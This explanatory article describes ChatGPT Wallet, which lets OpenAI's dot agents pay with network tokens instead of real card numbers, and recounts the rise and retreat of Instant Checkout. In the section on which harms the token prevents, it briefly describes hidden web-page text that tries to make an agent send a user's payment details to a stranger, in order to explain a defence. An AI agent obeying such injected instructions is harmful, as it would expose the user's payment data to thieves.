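# ChatGPT Wallet and purchases made by OpenAI's agents

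## What OpenAI launched and how a card payment works

ChatGPT Wallet is a payment service that lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user on websites and in software, pay for online orders with the user's own card. OpenAI launched it on November 13, 2026, in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user adds a card once. After that, the agent finds the goods and prepares the order, and the user reviews it and approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The shop receives a substitute card number, called a payment token, instead of the real one.

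Users buy directly from the business, not from OpenAI, and the business keeps control of prices, delivery, returns and customer service, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Constantin (2026), citing the broadcaster CNBC, reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that OpenAI does not take a cut of purchases for now.

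### Who can use it

The first users were subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, one of OpenAI's paid plans, who were at least 18, lived in the US and held an eligible US-issued card from one of the three partners. They are a small share of ChatGPT's users, who number 1.2 billion a week according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). OpenAI wanted to start small and learn from real purchases. It said that a shop's website may block an agent by accident, and that its payment or risk system may fail to recognise a legitimate order.

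Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, gives the condition simply as a US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express card. OpenAI's wording is narrower. It requires an "eligible" card, so some US cards may not work. The launch was the start of a rollout, so a Pro subscriber who met every condition on November 13 may still have had to wait.

Access has widened once since then, to American Express cardholders who subscribe to ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan than Pro (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*). American Express announced the change on December 2, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried two days later. These subscribers too must be 18 or over and in the US, and they must already have access to dots, the OpenAI agents through which Wallet works. Their card must be a US consumer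 or small business card that American Express itself issued.

Whether a Plus subscriber can use a Visa or Mastercard is less clear. Apetrei presents the Amex rollout as part of a wider opening by OpenAI, so those cards may now be accepted too, but Amex's news covers only Amex cards. Subscribers with other cards would do best to check their own accounts.

### Dots, ChatGPT Work and Codex

OpenAI describes Wallet as a way for agents to pay for purchases in three of its products: dots, ChatGPT Work and Codex. It began the rollout in dots only.

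On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots. Each dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement. Users reach their dot from ChatGPT, by text message, or in the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. Voorhees, in *OpenAI’s Dots*, reports that he used his more and more within days. OpenAI pitched dots mainly for tasks other than shopping. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, these include scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and debugging computer systems.

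ChatGPT Work is an agent for longer projects. It gathers information from a user's apps and files and turns it into finished documents, spreadsheets, slides or web apps, sometimes working for several hours. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. More than 5 million people were using Codex each week in July 2026, over a million of them for work outside software development, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

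At launch, anyone who wanted an agent to pay through Wallet had to use a dot. The other two might also need to pay for things. A coding agent, for example, could buy computing power or access to a paid data service in the middle of a job.

### From the Visa agreement to the launch

Wallet launched about five months after the first public step towards it. On June 10, 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced that they would build Visa's payment tools into OpenAI's agent system. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, the aim was for agents eventually to make purchases within limits set by the user, without the user having to check out by hand each time. The companies also talked about paying business invoices and coding agents buying their own computing power.

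The two companies had agreed to build something but did not yet know what users would see. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, told Axios that it might feel like Apple Pay or Shop Pay, which let a shopper pay with a stored card in a tap or two. Wallet is more like those services than like an agent spending freely, because the user confirms every order.

In August, a report described unreleased wallet code in OpenAI's desktop app, which OpenAI had merged Codex into the month before. The wallet launched about three months later, by which time Mastercard and American Express had joined Visa in the project. Unreleased code is still weak evidence of a coming product, because companies drop many features before release.

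ChatGPT Wallet was OpenAI's second attempt at shopping. Earlier in 2026, the company had wound down Instant Checkout, which let users buy things inside a ChatGPT conversation. *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, treats Wallet as a renewal of that effort.

### The other ChatGPT "wallet"

OpenAI has also used the word "wallet" for an account balance that has nothing to do with agents buying from shops. On the day of the launch, OpenAI's *Billing questions*, an index of help articles, still listed one titled "Using your ChatGPT wallet balance". That article is now titled *Using your ChatGPT balance*, but the help page on gift cards still says that the value of a redeemed card goes to the user's "OpenAI wallet balance".

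The balance is money stored in US dollars. It comes from gift cards, normally worth $15 to $250, and from account credits such as billing corrections. It pays only for OpenAI's own services, namely ChatGPT subscriptions, renewals and extra usage credits bought on the ChatGPT website. It cannot pay for subscriptions billed by Apple or Google, or for credits on the API, which developers use to build on OpenAI's models. Customers cannot withdraw it to a bank account or card.

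ChatGPT Wallet, by contrast, leaves the money with the card, and an outside business charges that card for each purchase. A dot therefore can't use a $50 gift card to buy a $50 pair of shoes. Gift-card money appears under Billing in the ChatGPT settings, while a Wallet purchase appears as a charge on the card account. If OpenAI refunds a subscription, any part the customer paid from the gift-card balance returns to that balance, according to OpenAI's gift-card help.

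### One charge, from the shop to the issuer and back

OpenAI says businesses can accept Wallet with the systems they already have. This is possible because the purchase goes through as a card payment.

Suppose somebody buys an $80 jacket online. Besides the shopper and the shop, three parties take part. The payment provider is a company, such as Stripe or Adyen, that processes card payments for the shop. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the shop's side and the shopper's side and sets the rules for both. The issuer is the bank or company that gave the shopper the card. The charge goes like this:

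1. The shopper enters the card number, expiry date and security code at the checkout, which passes them to the payment provider.
2. The provider, or the shop, may run the order through a fraud filter, software that scores it for risk. If the order gets through, the provider sends a request for $80 to the card network, usually by way of a bank that handles card payments on the shop's behalf.
3. The network reads the first digits of the card number, which identify the issuer, and forwards the request.
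4. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the shopper has enough credit or money, and that the purchase does not look like fraud. Then it approves or declines.
5. The answer travels back along the same route, and the shop confirms the order or asks for another card.

All of this normally takes a few seconds. When an order fails, the shop's own fraud filter may have blocked it before a payment request reached the issuing bank, or the bank may have declined the payment. The shopper often cannot tell which from the message on the screen.

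American Express is a partial exception to this scheme because it runs a network and also issues most of the cards on it, whereas banks issue Visa and Mastercard cards. In an Amex purchase, American Express therefore usually both carries the message and decides whether to approve the payment. Apetrei reports that American Express runs its own validation and risk checks on Wallet purchases, which is the issuer's job in step 4. The condition for Plus subscribers specifies American Express-issued cards because some banks also issue cards that run on the Amex network and carry its logo.

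### Authorisation, settlement, refund and chargeback

After those five steps, the shop has not yet received any money. The issuer has given an **authorisation**, which means it has agreed to the charge and set aside $80 of the shopper's credit or bank balance. This is why a purchase often appears as "pending" in a banking app. If the shop never claims the money, for example because the jacket is out of stock, the hold expires after some days and the $80 becomes available again.

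To get paid, the shop has to claim the amount. Shops that ship goods often do this when the parcel leaves. **Settlement** follows, usually within a few working days. The issuer pays the shop through the network, and each party along the way keeps a fee. In the US those fees commonly add up to 2 or 3 per cent on a credit card, so the shop might receive about $78 of the $80. The shopper then owes the issuer the full $80 or, with a debit card, has already paid it.

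Money can come back to the shopper in two ways, which differ in who starts them. The shop starts a **refund**. When the shopper returns the jacket, the shop agrees to refund it, and its payment provider sends a credit to the card. If the shop cancels the order before it has claimed the payment, it can release the hold, and there is nothing to refund.

A **chargeback** starts when a cardholder disputes a payment with the issuer. Typical grounds are that the goods never came, that they were defective, or that the cardholder never authorised the purchase. If the issuer finds that the complaint fits the network's rules, it can reverse the payment through the network without the shop's agreement, and the money comes out of the shop's side. The shop can fight this with evidence, such as a delivery record, and it may win. Its provider often charges it a fee for the dispute as well.

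In an ordinary Visa payment, the shop grants the refund and the card issuer takes the complaint, while Visa supplies the rules, the messages and some of the fraud tools. Axios's June report that Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds for agents' purchases is therefore probably shorthand. A Wallet user with a defective jacket can still turn to the shop and the issuer, and OpenAI says the card's existing protections continue to apply to eligible disputes of that kind.

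### Who bears the loss from fraud

When a thief uses a stolen card number in an online shop, the cardholder usually pays nothing. US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, and the networks and issuers generally waive even that. A different law covers debit cards, with a limit that depends on how quickly the customer reports the problem, but the big networks' own policies often cover those customers too.

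The loss then falls on either the issuer or the shop. The issuer usually bears it when a chip card is used in a physical shop. Online, the shop usually bears it, losing the $80 to a chargeback after often having already posted the jacket to the thief. The issuer's approval in step 4 does not protect the shop, because an authorisation means that the account could cover the payment at that moment and does not guarantee that the right person was spending the money.

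One common way for an online shop to shift this risk is to request an extra identity check through a system called 3-D Secure, in which the issuer may ask the shopper to confirm the purchase in a banking app or with a one-time code. If the check succeeds, the issuer generally becomes liable for fraud. Many US shops use 3-D Secure sparingly because each extra step at checkout makes some honest customers give up. They rely on their fraud filters instead, and because they would bear the loss, they have good reason to reject an order that looks odd even when the issuer would have approved it.

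## How an agent pays without seeing the card number

A ChatGPT Wallet payment takes the same route from the shop to the issuer as the payment for the $80 jacket. At checkout, however, the agent and the shop get a payment token instead of the number printed on the user's card. The card network issues the token once the user has approved the order.

In an invented example, Nora, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber, asks her dot for a coffee grinder that costs less than $130 in total and will arrive by Friday. The dot finds one for $115.00. Delivery adds $5.20 and sales tax $9.20, for a total of $129.40.

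### Adding the card

Nora first needs to add a card, which she does only once. She can open the Wallet menu in the settings or ask her dot to help. Either way, she types the card number, expiry date and security code into a secure form separate from the chat. *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes this step based on OpenAI's help article *Making purchases with ChatGPT Wallet* and its privacy notice. A payment processor receives what Nora types. OpenAI gets a tokenised version of the card and a few details such as the last four digits, but not the full number or the security code.

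The separate form matters because an agent can read whatever is in its conversation. If Nora pasted her card number into the chat, the dot would have it, and the token would protect her much less. OpenAI tells users of all its services to keep card numbers, security codes and PINs out of conversations and uploaded files.

The issuer may then check that the card is Nora's by sending her a code or asking her to confirm in its app. Customers of Chase, a large US bank, have to approve the link in the Chase app. Without such a check, a thief with a stolen card number could add it to his own Wallet and approve purchases with his own fingerprint. Soon after Apple Pay launched in 2014, criminals loaded stolen cards onto their own phones in this way.

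The help article also clarifies which cards OpenAI considers "eligible". According to Park, Wallet in mid-November accepted US-issued credit cards from American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa, but not debit or virtual cards. Chase is an odd inclusion because it is an issuer whose cards run on the big networks. OpenAI probably lists it separately because of the extra step in the Chase app. Nora adds a Visa credit card ending in 4821.

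### Two routes to an order

The dot now prepares the order up to the point of payment. It can use either the shop's ordinary website in a browser or a plugin with structured actions, such as managing a cart, according to AI Founders' *OpenAI vyřešilo platby agentů. O nákupu teď rozhoduje váš bot firewall* (2026), a Czech article that draws on the technology site The Decoder.

In the browser, the dot opens the product page, puts the grinder in the cart, fills in Nora's address and chooses a delivery option, just as she would. This can work at a shop that doesn't support ChatGPT Wallet, if the site lets the dot in. But the dot has to interpret pages designed for people. It may overlook an already ticked box for a $12 extended warranty, or pick the 220-volt model by mistake when the page offers two models.

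With a plugin, the agent doesn't have to guess this way, because the shop gives it a set of named actions. OpenAI's *Product checkout conversion spec* gives an idea of what these look like. A shop that follows it provides an action called "checkout_session", to which ChatGPT sends a list of items. Each item must have a product ID and a quantity, while the name, price, pictures and seller are optional. OpenAI tells shops to use the IDs to look up the real price and stock in their own catalogue. So if ChatGPT still has last week's price of $109.00 for Nora's grinder, the shop's checkout should correct it to $115.00 before she pays.

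OpenAI is still testing these plugins with approved partners. The specification describes ChatGPT opening a shop's checkout inside the conversation and does not mention Wallet, so a dot that pays with Wallet may use somewhat different actions.

Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, lets those shops offer structured actions on their web pages through a proposed standard called WebMCP. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shopify extended these actions to the checkout in September, so an agent in a browser can update the order and, once the buyer confirms, place it.

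Filling a cart is much less dangerous than paying for it, whichever route the agent takes. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops' developers, suggests giving agents separate permissions for each. It rates browsing products and changing a cart as low risk, and completing a purchase as high risk. Wallet also asks for the user's approval before the agent completes a purchase, so a mistake in the cart costs Nora nothing until she approves.

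### Review, security check and record

Nora's dot sends her an approval request that lists the shop, the grinder, the $129.40 total, the Visa card, the delivery details and any repeat payment terms. She presses Approve and confirms with Face ID. If her device does not support such a check, she can follow a link or scan a QR code and approve on a phone signed in to the same account. According to Park's account of the Wallet terms, OpenAI does not receive her raw face or fingerprint data when the phone does the check itself.

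The total deserves the closest look because the user may be seeing it for the first time. In OpenAI's demonstration video, a user asks a dot named Rufus for a gift of around $100. The dot suggests a set of herbs for $59.97 before tax, and the user agrees. The approval request is for $66.30. Similarly, Nora may have read "$115.00" in the chat, but the charge to her card will be $129.40.

Nora's approval also creates a record of what she has allowed the dot to buy. Under the terms, it covers only the shop, items, amount, card and delivery details on the screen. If something important changes before payment, the dot has to ask again. For example, if the $5.20 delivery option sells out for the week and the next one costs $12.00, the total rises to $136.20. That is above the limit Nora set, so her first approval should no longer be enough. It's less clear whether the dot would have to ask again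 if the tax changed by two cents.

### From the token to the charge

The dot only now gets a card number it can use, when Visa issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. In this example, the token's number ends in 7306. The dot enters these details on the shop's payment page, in the boxes where Nora would have typed her own.

The shop's payment provider sends Visa a request for $129.40 from the card ending in 7306. Visa recognises the number as a token, finds the real card behind it and passes the request to Nora's bank, which decides whether to approve it, as it would for any online purchase. If the bank approves and no fraud filter has stopped the order, the shop confirms it and the dot tells Nora. Her statement will show a $129.40 payment to the shop on her real card, which ends in 4821.

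However, the shop's receipt may show 7306. The dot in OpenAI's video warns the user about this in its last message. If Nora later phones the shop and gives the last four digits of her own card, the shop may not find the order, so it is safer for her to keep the order number.

The table shows who normally sees what in this purchase.

| | Nora | Her dot | The shop | Visa | Nora's bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
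| The grinder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in an ordinary card payment | Not in an ordinary card payment |
| The total, $129.40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Real card number | Yes | No, at most the last four digits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Token | Perhaps its last four digits, on the receipt | Enters it at the checkout | Yes, or its provider does | Yes | Usually |
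| Record of her approval | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Many shops never handle a full card number, because their payment provider supplies the boxes on the payment page and collects what the customer enters. In those shops, the token goes straight to the provider.

OpenAI promises that the dot cannot see the real card details, but the dot does use the substitute details in the token. It isn't clear whether the AI model reads the token's digits or separate software enters them into the form. Nora's real card number is unaffected either way, but the difference could matter if someone tricked the model into revealing the token.

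### How a token stands in for a card

Card networks used tokens long before AI agents began to shop. The network keeps an entry for each token in a protected database called a token vault. The entry for Nora's purchase would link the token ending in 7306 to the card ending in 4821 and record who requested the token, when it expires and whether it is still active. This link exists only in the vault. The network does not calculate the token from the card number, so a thief who has the token cannot work out the card number from it.

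One card can have many tokens. Nora may already have one in her phone and another with a streaming service. If the token from the grinder shop leaks, Visa can cancel it, and her other tokens and plastic card will keep working. If the card number itself leaked, her bank would have to send her a new card, and she would have to update the number everywhere she had saved it.

Because every charge has to pass through the vault, the network can also restrict how a token is used. It can add conditions to the token's entry, such as a particular shop, a maximum amount or an end date, and refuse any charge that doesn't meet them. Cloudflare's *Agentic Commerce*, an undated test page for agent payments, describes networks checking that both the shop and the amount match what the user approved. If Nora's token had those limits, a thief could not use it for $129.40 at another shop, or for $400 at the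 same one.

Many token payments also include a cryptogram, a one-time code that proves the request comes from the device or company to which the network gave the token. A stolen token is of little use without a fresh cryptogram. Cryptograms are too long for the security-code box on an ordinary web form, which holds three or four digits, so the networks can instead produce a short code that fits and works only for a limited time. OpenAI has said that the Wallet token comes with its own security code, which may be one of these short codes.

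An ordinary card form accepts the token because the form can't check whether a number belongs to a real card. It usually checks the length, the opening digits and a checksum that catches typing errors. Starting from the right, the form doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The sum must be a multiple of 10. For example, Stripe's test number 4242 4242 4242 4242 passes because each 4 doubles to 8 and each 2 stays the same, so the eight pairs add up to 80.

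Networks choose tokens that pass the same test as card numbers and begin with digits that identify the right network, so the shop handles the rest as a normal card payment. This is why the tokens work with existing checkouts, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. Pogorelec also warns that the fraud software in front of those checkouts may still refuse the order.

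### Compared with Apple Pay and single-use cards

AI Founders likens Wallet to paying with Apple Pay at a till. The comparison is good for the card number, because Apple Pay also gives the shop a network token instead of the real number. It also requires Face ID, a fingerprint or a passcode before a payment.

Online, though, a shop has to add Apple Pay to its checkout before anybody can use it. The phone then sends the token and a cryptogram through a channel Apple designed for the purpose. ChatGPT Wallet's token goes into the normal card fields, so in principle it can work at shops that have never added Apple Pay. But a shop may not realise it is dealing with a token or an agent, and may judge the order as it would judge a stranger typing in a card number.

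A single-use virtual card is an extra card number that a bank or payment company creates for a customer and that stops working after one purchase. Like Wallet, it works with an ordinary card form and keeps the real number from the shop. The main difference is that the company that issued a virtual card knows which account it is linked to, whereas for a network token the card network knows this.

Shoppers may find it hard to tell virtual cards from network tokens, partly because OpenAI uses both terms for the same thing. It calls the payment method a virtual card in the dot's message to its user in the launch video, and a network token in its developer guide, according to Park. The difference can matter because, if a virtual card comes from a company other than the user's bank, the purchase may reach the user's real card as a payment to that company. This can affect rewards and complicate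 disputes. OpenAI says that Wallet charges the selected card, which keeps its rewards and dispute protections.

### What the card networks add for agents

An ordinary token hides the card number, but the bank can't tell from it whether software filled the cart or whether the cardholder wanted the items. Visa, Mastercard and American Express have each built a programme to supply some of this information.

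Visa's system is called Visa Intelligent Commerce. When Visa (2026) announced its partnership with OpenAI in June, it described tokens that work only for specific agents and uses, a way to identify the agent, and continuous monitoring for fraud. The system also lets users set spending limits, restrict the kinds of shops an agent can use, and decide when it must ask for approval. Nora could allow her dot to spend up to $150 on household goods, and Visa could refuse a $150 charge from a jeweller. Wallet does not offer these limits yet, but OpenAI plans to add them. For now, Nora approves each purchase herself.

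Visa executive Jack Forestell told Fortune (2026) that the company was also changing its "whole token framework and data capture process" to prevent purchases from going wrong between the customer and the shop. If Nora asks for one grinder and the shop correctly processes an order for two, the error happened in between, and somebody will need a record of what she asked for.

Mastercard launched its programme, Agent Pay, in 2025. Like Visa's, it uses tokens that belong to a particular agent. Mastercard also explains to shops how card networks certify agents. An agent that passes is added to a registry of trusted agents, which a shop can check directly or through the company that protects its website. The shop then knows that the networks have vetted the agent and that it follows their rules. This helps small shops, which could hardly investigate every AI company whose agents try to buy from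 them. But certification applies to the agent in general rather than to each order, so a certified agent can still buy the wrong product.

American Express calls its version Agentic Commerce Experiences. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes how cardholders link their card to an agent in the Amex app, where they can also see all their linked agents and review outstanding purchases. The system also records and checks what the cardholder intends to buy, and shops can use the result when they assess an order. American Express usually both runs the network and issues the card, so it can compare the intended purchase with the charge without passing the information to a separate bank.

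It is unclear how much of these programmes Wallet already uses. Luke Gebb of American Express called Wallet the company's first integration of Agentic Commerce Experiences. Visa presented Intelligent Commerce as the basis of its work with OpenAI, but that was five months before the launch. Mastercard is a launch partner, so Wallet probably uses at least part of Agent Pay. Nora cannot tell from this information which controls apply to her $129.40 payment.

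### The token's unpublished limits

OpenAI has described what the Wallet token consists of and when the network issues it. It does not appear to have published how far the token can go once it exists. Four things would be useful to know:

- whether the token works for one charge or several
- whether it works only at the shop that the user approved
- whether the network refuses any amount above the approved total
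- how long the token stays valid

The strictest answer to each question would be the safest, but it would break some normal purchases. A shop that sends an order in two parcels may charge for each separately. A subscription needs a charge every month, and the approval screen shows the terms of repeat payments. So at least some Wallet purchases presumably need either a token that still works after the first charge or a way to get another.

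OpenAI was more specific about Instant Checkout, saying that its payment token was valid only for specific amounts and shops. Visa's description of tokens for specific uses suggests that Wallet's tokens are limited in a similar way, as does the rule that an approval covers only the shop and amount on the screen. But that rule sets out what the dot is allowed to do. It is unclear whether the network would also block a charge if the dot or a thief broke the rule.

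### Which harms the token prevents

The token is good at preventing the theft and reuse of the real card number. Suppose criminals break into the grinder shop's systems in January, or have hidden a program on its payment page that copies whatever customers enter. They get the number ending in 7306, but they can't find Nora's real card number from it. If the token has expired or works only at that shop, they can do very little with it. If it has neither limit, they could use it much like a stolen card number until Visa or the bank noticed. Nora's protection in this case therefore depends on the token's limits, which are unpublished.

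Web pages can contain hidden text that tries to give an agent new instructions, for example to send the user's payment details to a stranger. Because the dot gets a token instead of Nora's card number, it can't leak the number. The network issues the token only after she approves, so a manipulated dot has no Wallet payment details to leak before then.

This protection covers only payments through Wallet. If Nora has a card saved in her account at a shop and lets the dot sign in there, the site may offer to charge that card, and the purchase would not need a Wallet token. Users who want the check on every purchase would be wise to keep saved cards out of shop accounts their agent can use.

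The token also doesn't protect Nora from a bad order. If the dot picks the wrong grinder, or a fake shop takes the $129.40 and sends nothing, the payment still goes through as it would for an honest sale. Nora can catch the problem by checking the approval screen and, if she misses it, she has the right to dispute the charge.

AI Founders argues that a token with a fingerprint largely settles who pays when an agent makes a mistake, because a person has approved each payment. The fingerprint is good evidence that Nora approved $129.40 for a grinder from that shop, but not that the shop described the grinder honestly or that the dot was right to choose it. People will probably still argue about those two points.

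The shop also learns as much about Nora as it would from any other online order. It has her name and address, and usually her email address or phone number. A hacker who broke into its systems would still get these details.

### Was it the first?

OpenAI calls Wallet the first product of its kind to both hide the real card details from the agent that pays and require a security check for each purchase. Park notes that the announcement includes no comparison with other products to support this claim.

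ChatGPT Wallet was not the first way for a consumer's agent to pay. AI Founders, relying on The Decoder, reports that Anthropic's Claude Duet, Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok Bot could already make payments. Some of these payments used single-use cards from Link, Stripe's wallet service. A single-use card hides the real card number from the shop and can hide it from the agent too. So OpenAI's rivals seem to have had at least part of what the first half of its claim describes.

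The payments company MoonPay had already unveiled a wallet called PayBox in July (Roberts, 2026, *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet*). People without technical knowledge can connect it to Claude or ChatGPT so that the AI can shop for them.

The claim that OpenAI was first is more plausible if it covers both features together. An earlier product would then count only if it hid the card details *and* required a security check such as Face ID for every purchase. If Muse, for example, let users turn off the check for small purchases, it would not count, and OpenAI could still be first. The reports on the rival agents don't settle this. AI Founders itself instead sees OpenAI's contribution in the direct link to the card networks' own tokens and in the size of ChatGPT's audience once Wallet opens to more of it.

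## How Wallet differs from Instant Checkout

Instant Checkout, OpenAI's first attempt at letting people buy things through ChatGPT, required each shop to connect its systems to ChatGPT, either directly or through a platform such as Etsy. With Wallet, an agent can use the shop's own checkout instead. Most of the other differences follow from this.

### The launch in September 2025

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on September 29, 2025. It let ChatGPT users in the US, including those on the free plan, buy from US Etsy sellers. When a user asked for gift ideas, for example, ChatGPT listed products from across the web, some with a Buy button. The user pressed it, confirmed the delivery and payment details, and paid without leaving the conversation. At first, users could buy only one item at a time. OpenAI said in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that it would add carts with several items and that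 more than a million Shopify merchants would join soon.

OpenAI built the feature with the payment provider Stripe. They also published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard for the messages that an AI agent and a shop exchange during a purchase. Stripe argued that shops needed a common standard because they could not realistically build a separate connection for every new agent.

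Walmart (2025) announced on October 14 that it would join too, so that customers could plan meals or restock household goods in a chat. According to Fortune (2025), shopping in ChatGPT could eventually take significant market share from Google's search advertising.

### How an order reached the shop

If Nora had bought her coffee grinder through Instant Checkout, ChatGPT would have found it in the shop's **product feed**, a file that lists the shop's products with their prices, stock and delivery options. The shop would already have sent this file to OpenAI, which asks shops in its commerce documentation to send a new copy every day.

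Once Nora chose it, ChatGPT would have opened a **checkout session**, a temporary record of the order on the shop's system. ChatGPT would have sent the product's ID and Nora's address, and the shop would have replied with the tax, the delivery options and the total. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* requires the shop to include the whole cart in every reply, so ChatGPT never has to calculate a total. If Nora had chosen a different delivery option, the shop would have sent back a new total.

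For the payment, OpenAI asked the shop's payment provider for a token with a maximum amount and an expiry date. Stripe's token worked only at one shop and only for the total of one cart. OpenAI passed the token to the shop, which ran its own risk checks, then either charged the card or declined the order.

After the sale, the shop sent ChatGPT **order updates**, automatic messages about changes to the order, such as a refund. The shop was the seller throughout. According to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, the shop's name appeared on the customer's card statement, and the shop handled refunds and chargebacks.

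### What a shop had to build

OpenAI said that a shop already using Stripe could turn on agent payments with as little as one line of code. But the shop also needed the product feed, the order updates and five functions that let ChatGPT create, change, complete, cancel or look up a checkout session.

Before going live, the shop had to show in a test system that all this worked. The tests included a change of delivery option, an out-of-stock item, a declined card and repeated requests. If the connection drops just after ChatGPT places an order, ChatGPT may send the order again, and the shop's system has to recognise the duplicate so that Nora doesn't get two grinders.

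A large retailer has developers who can build the connection, but a shop with three employees usually doesn't. Etsy and Shopify mattered so much to the plan because each could build it once for all the sellers on its platform.

### The retreat of March 2026

Shopify planned to start opening AI checkouts, including ChatGPT's, to its merchants on January 26, 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify confirms a 4% fee on sales made through ChatGPT* (2026). Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates OpenAI's removal of Instant Checkout to March 4. At an investor conference that day, Walmart executive Daniel Danker called Instant Checkout "a very temporary moment in time," according to Retail Insight Network, which cites CNBC.

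A week later, Shopify told merchants in an email that buyers would soon be able to "complete purchases inside ChatGPT". This was misleading because buyers would pay on the merchant's own site, which would open in a browser within the ChatGPT app or in a separate tab, according to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026). OpenAI told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout was "moving to Apps", meaning retailers' own apps inside ChatGPT.

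On March 24, OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough, so the company would let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Walmart's new ChatGPT app came out the same day, and lets customers link their Walmart account, use its loyalty scheme and pay through Walmart. Other retailers, including Instacart and Lowe's, have apps that send customers to the retailers' own websites to pay.

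### Why Instant Checkout sold so little

Few of the promised million shops were connected. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said in March that only about a dozen of its merchants were using AI tools, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* gives the same number for ChatGPT's checkout specifically.

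But this can't be the whole explanation. Etsy had millions of items on sale through Instant Checkout, but a spokesperson says in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) that Etsy did not see a large volume of sales.

Merchants also had to pay OpenAI a fee, which OpenAI had described only as "small". In January, The Information reported that Shopify merchants would pay 4 per cent, which OpenAI had not yet confirmed, according to InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026). Shopify then confirmed the figure, and Shopifreaks estimates that merchants would pay about 7 per cent in total, including card processing. On Nora's $129.40 order, the merchant would have paid about $9 in fees, including $5.18 to OpenAI.

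The 4 per cent fee is well established for Shopify merchants, but it is unclear whether Etsy or Walmart paid the same. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that merchants found the fee too expensive and that it kept many from joining. A commentator quoted by Retail Brew (2026) found it reasonable, because shoppers coming from ChatGPT already know what they want. The fee may well have put off merchants, but it doesn't explain shoppers' behaviour well, because they didn't pay it.

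Errors were another problem. Ortutay and Sweet call the process error-prone but don't say how often it failed. Leigh McKenzie of Semrush, the marketing software company that owns Search Engine Land, blames the difficulty of keeping data on tens of millions of products consistent and current. With a daily feed, if the last grinder sold at noon, ChatGPT might keep recommending it until the shop sent an update. The checkout session should catch this before payment, but Nora would learn that her grinder was unavailable only when she tried to buy it.

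The checkout was also very limited. Each session allowed only one address and one delivery option. Danker told Wired that customers were afraid of getting five boxes when they wanted everything in one, and did not want to buy one item separately when they already had others in their Walmart cart. In October 2025, an executive at a large retailer told Modern Retail that the feature still needed coupons, live stock information, loyalty points and store pick-up, but it never got any of them.

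Retailers disliked Instant Checkout partly because it took control away from them. An Etsy spokesperson said it mainly gave the company information after a purchase was complete, whereas an app could provide data about shoppers earlier. Marshal Cohen of the market research firm Circana said retailers want the chance to show customers other products, which a Buy button in another company's app doesn't give them.

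EcomCrew adds that OpenAI never built a system to collect and pay state sales taxes, and takes this as a sign that sales stayed low. This is weak evidence, because in the published design the shop calculated and charged the tax.

Finally, many people chose products in ChatGPT and paid elsewhere. OpenAI's staff noticed this, according to The Information's report. The best figure comes from Walmart. Danker told Wired that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was a third as high for products sold inside ChatGPT as for those that required a click through to Walmart's website. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) repeats the figure.

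Walmart's comparison was not a controlled experiment. The two groups of products were different, and people who clicked through to Walmart may already have been keener to buy. The figure therefore doesn't prove that the checkout in ChatGPT drove away two thirds of the buyers. Neither Axios nor Modern Retail gives the actual rates or the number of sales behind it.

Shopify's figures also suggest that people were willing to buy what an AI recommended. In November 2025, Finkelstein said that orders attributed to AI searches had grown elevenfold since January, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*, though they may have started from a very small base. Because so few merchants sold inside ChatGPT, nearly all of these customers must have paid elsewhere.

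Habit and trust were probably the main reasons shoppers stayed away. Etsy is the best evidence for this. It had plenty to sell, and the one-item limit should have hurt it much less than Walmart because people often buy a single gift there. McKenzie also points to trust, saying that shoppers still prefer checkouts they know, such as Apple Pay or Amazon's one-click ordering. For Walmart, the limited checkout was probably just as important.

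### Was it retired or only reduced?

Ortutay and Sweet write that OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March, and The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* says the same. OpenAI's own statements are less definite. In its March 24 post, OpenAI criticises only the "initial version" and never says that the feature has ended.

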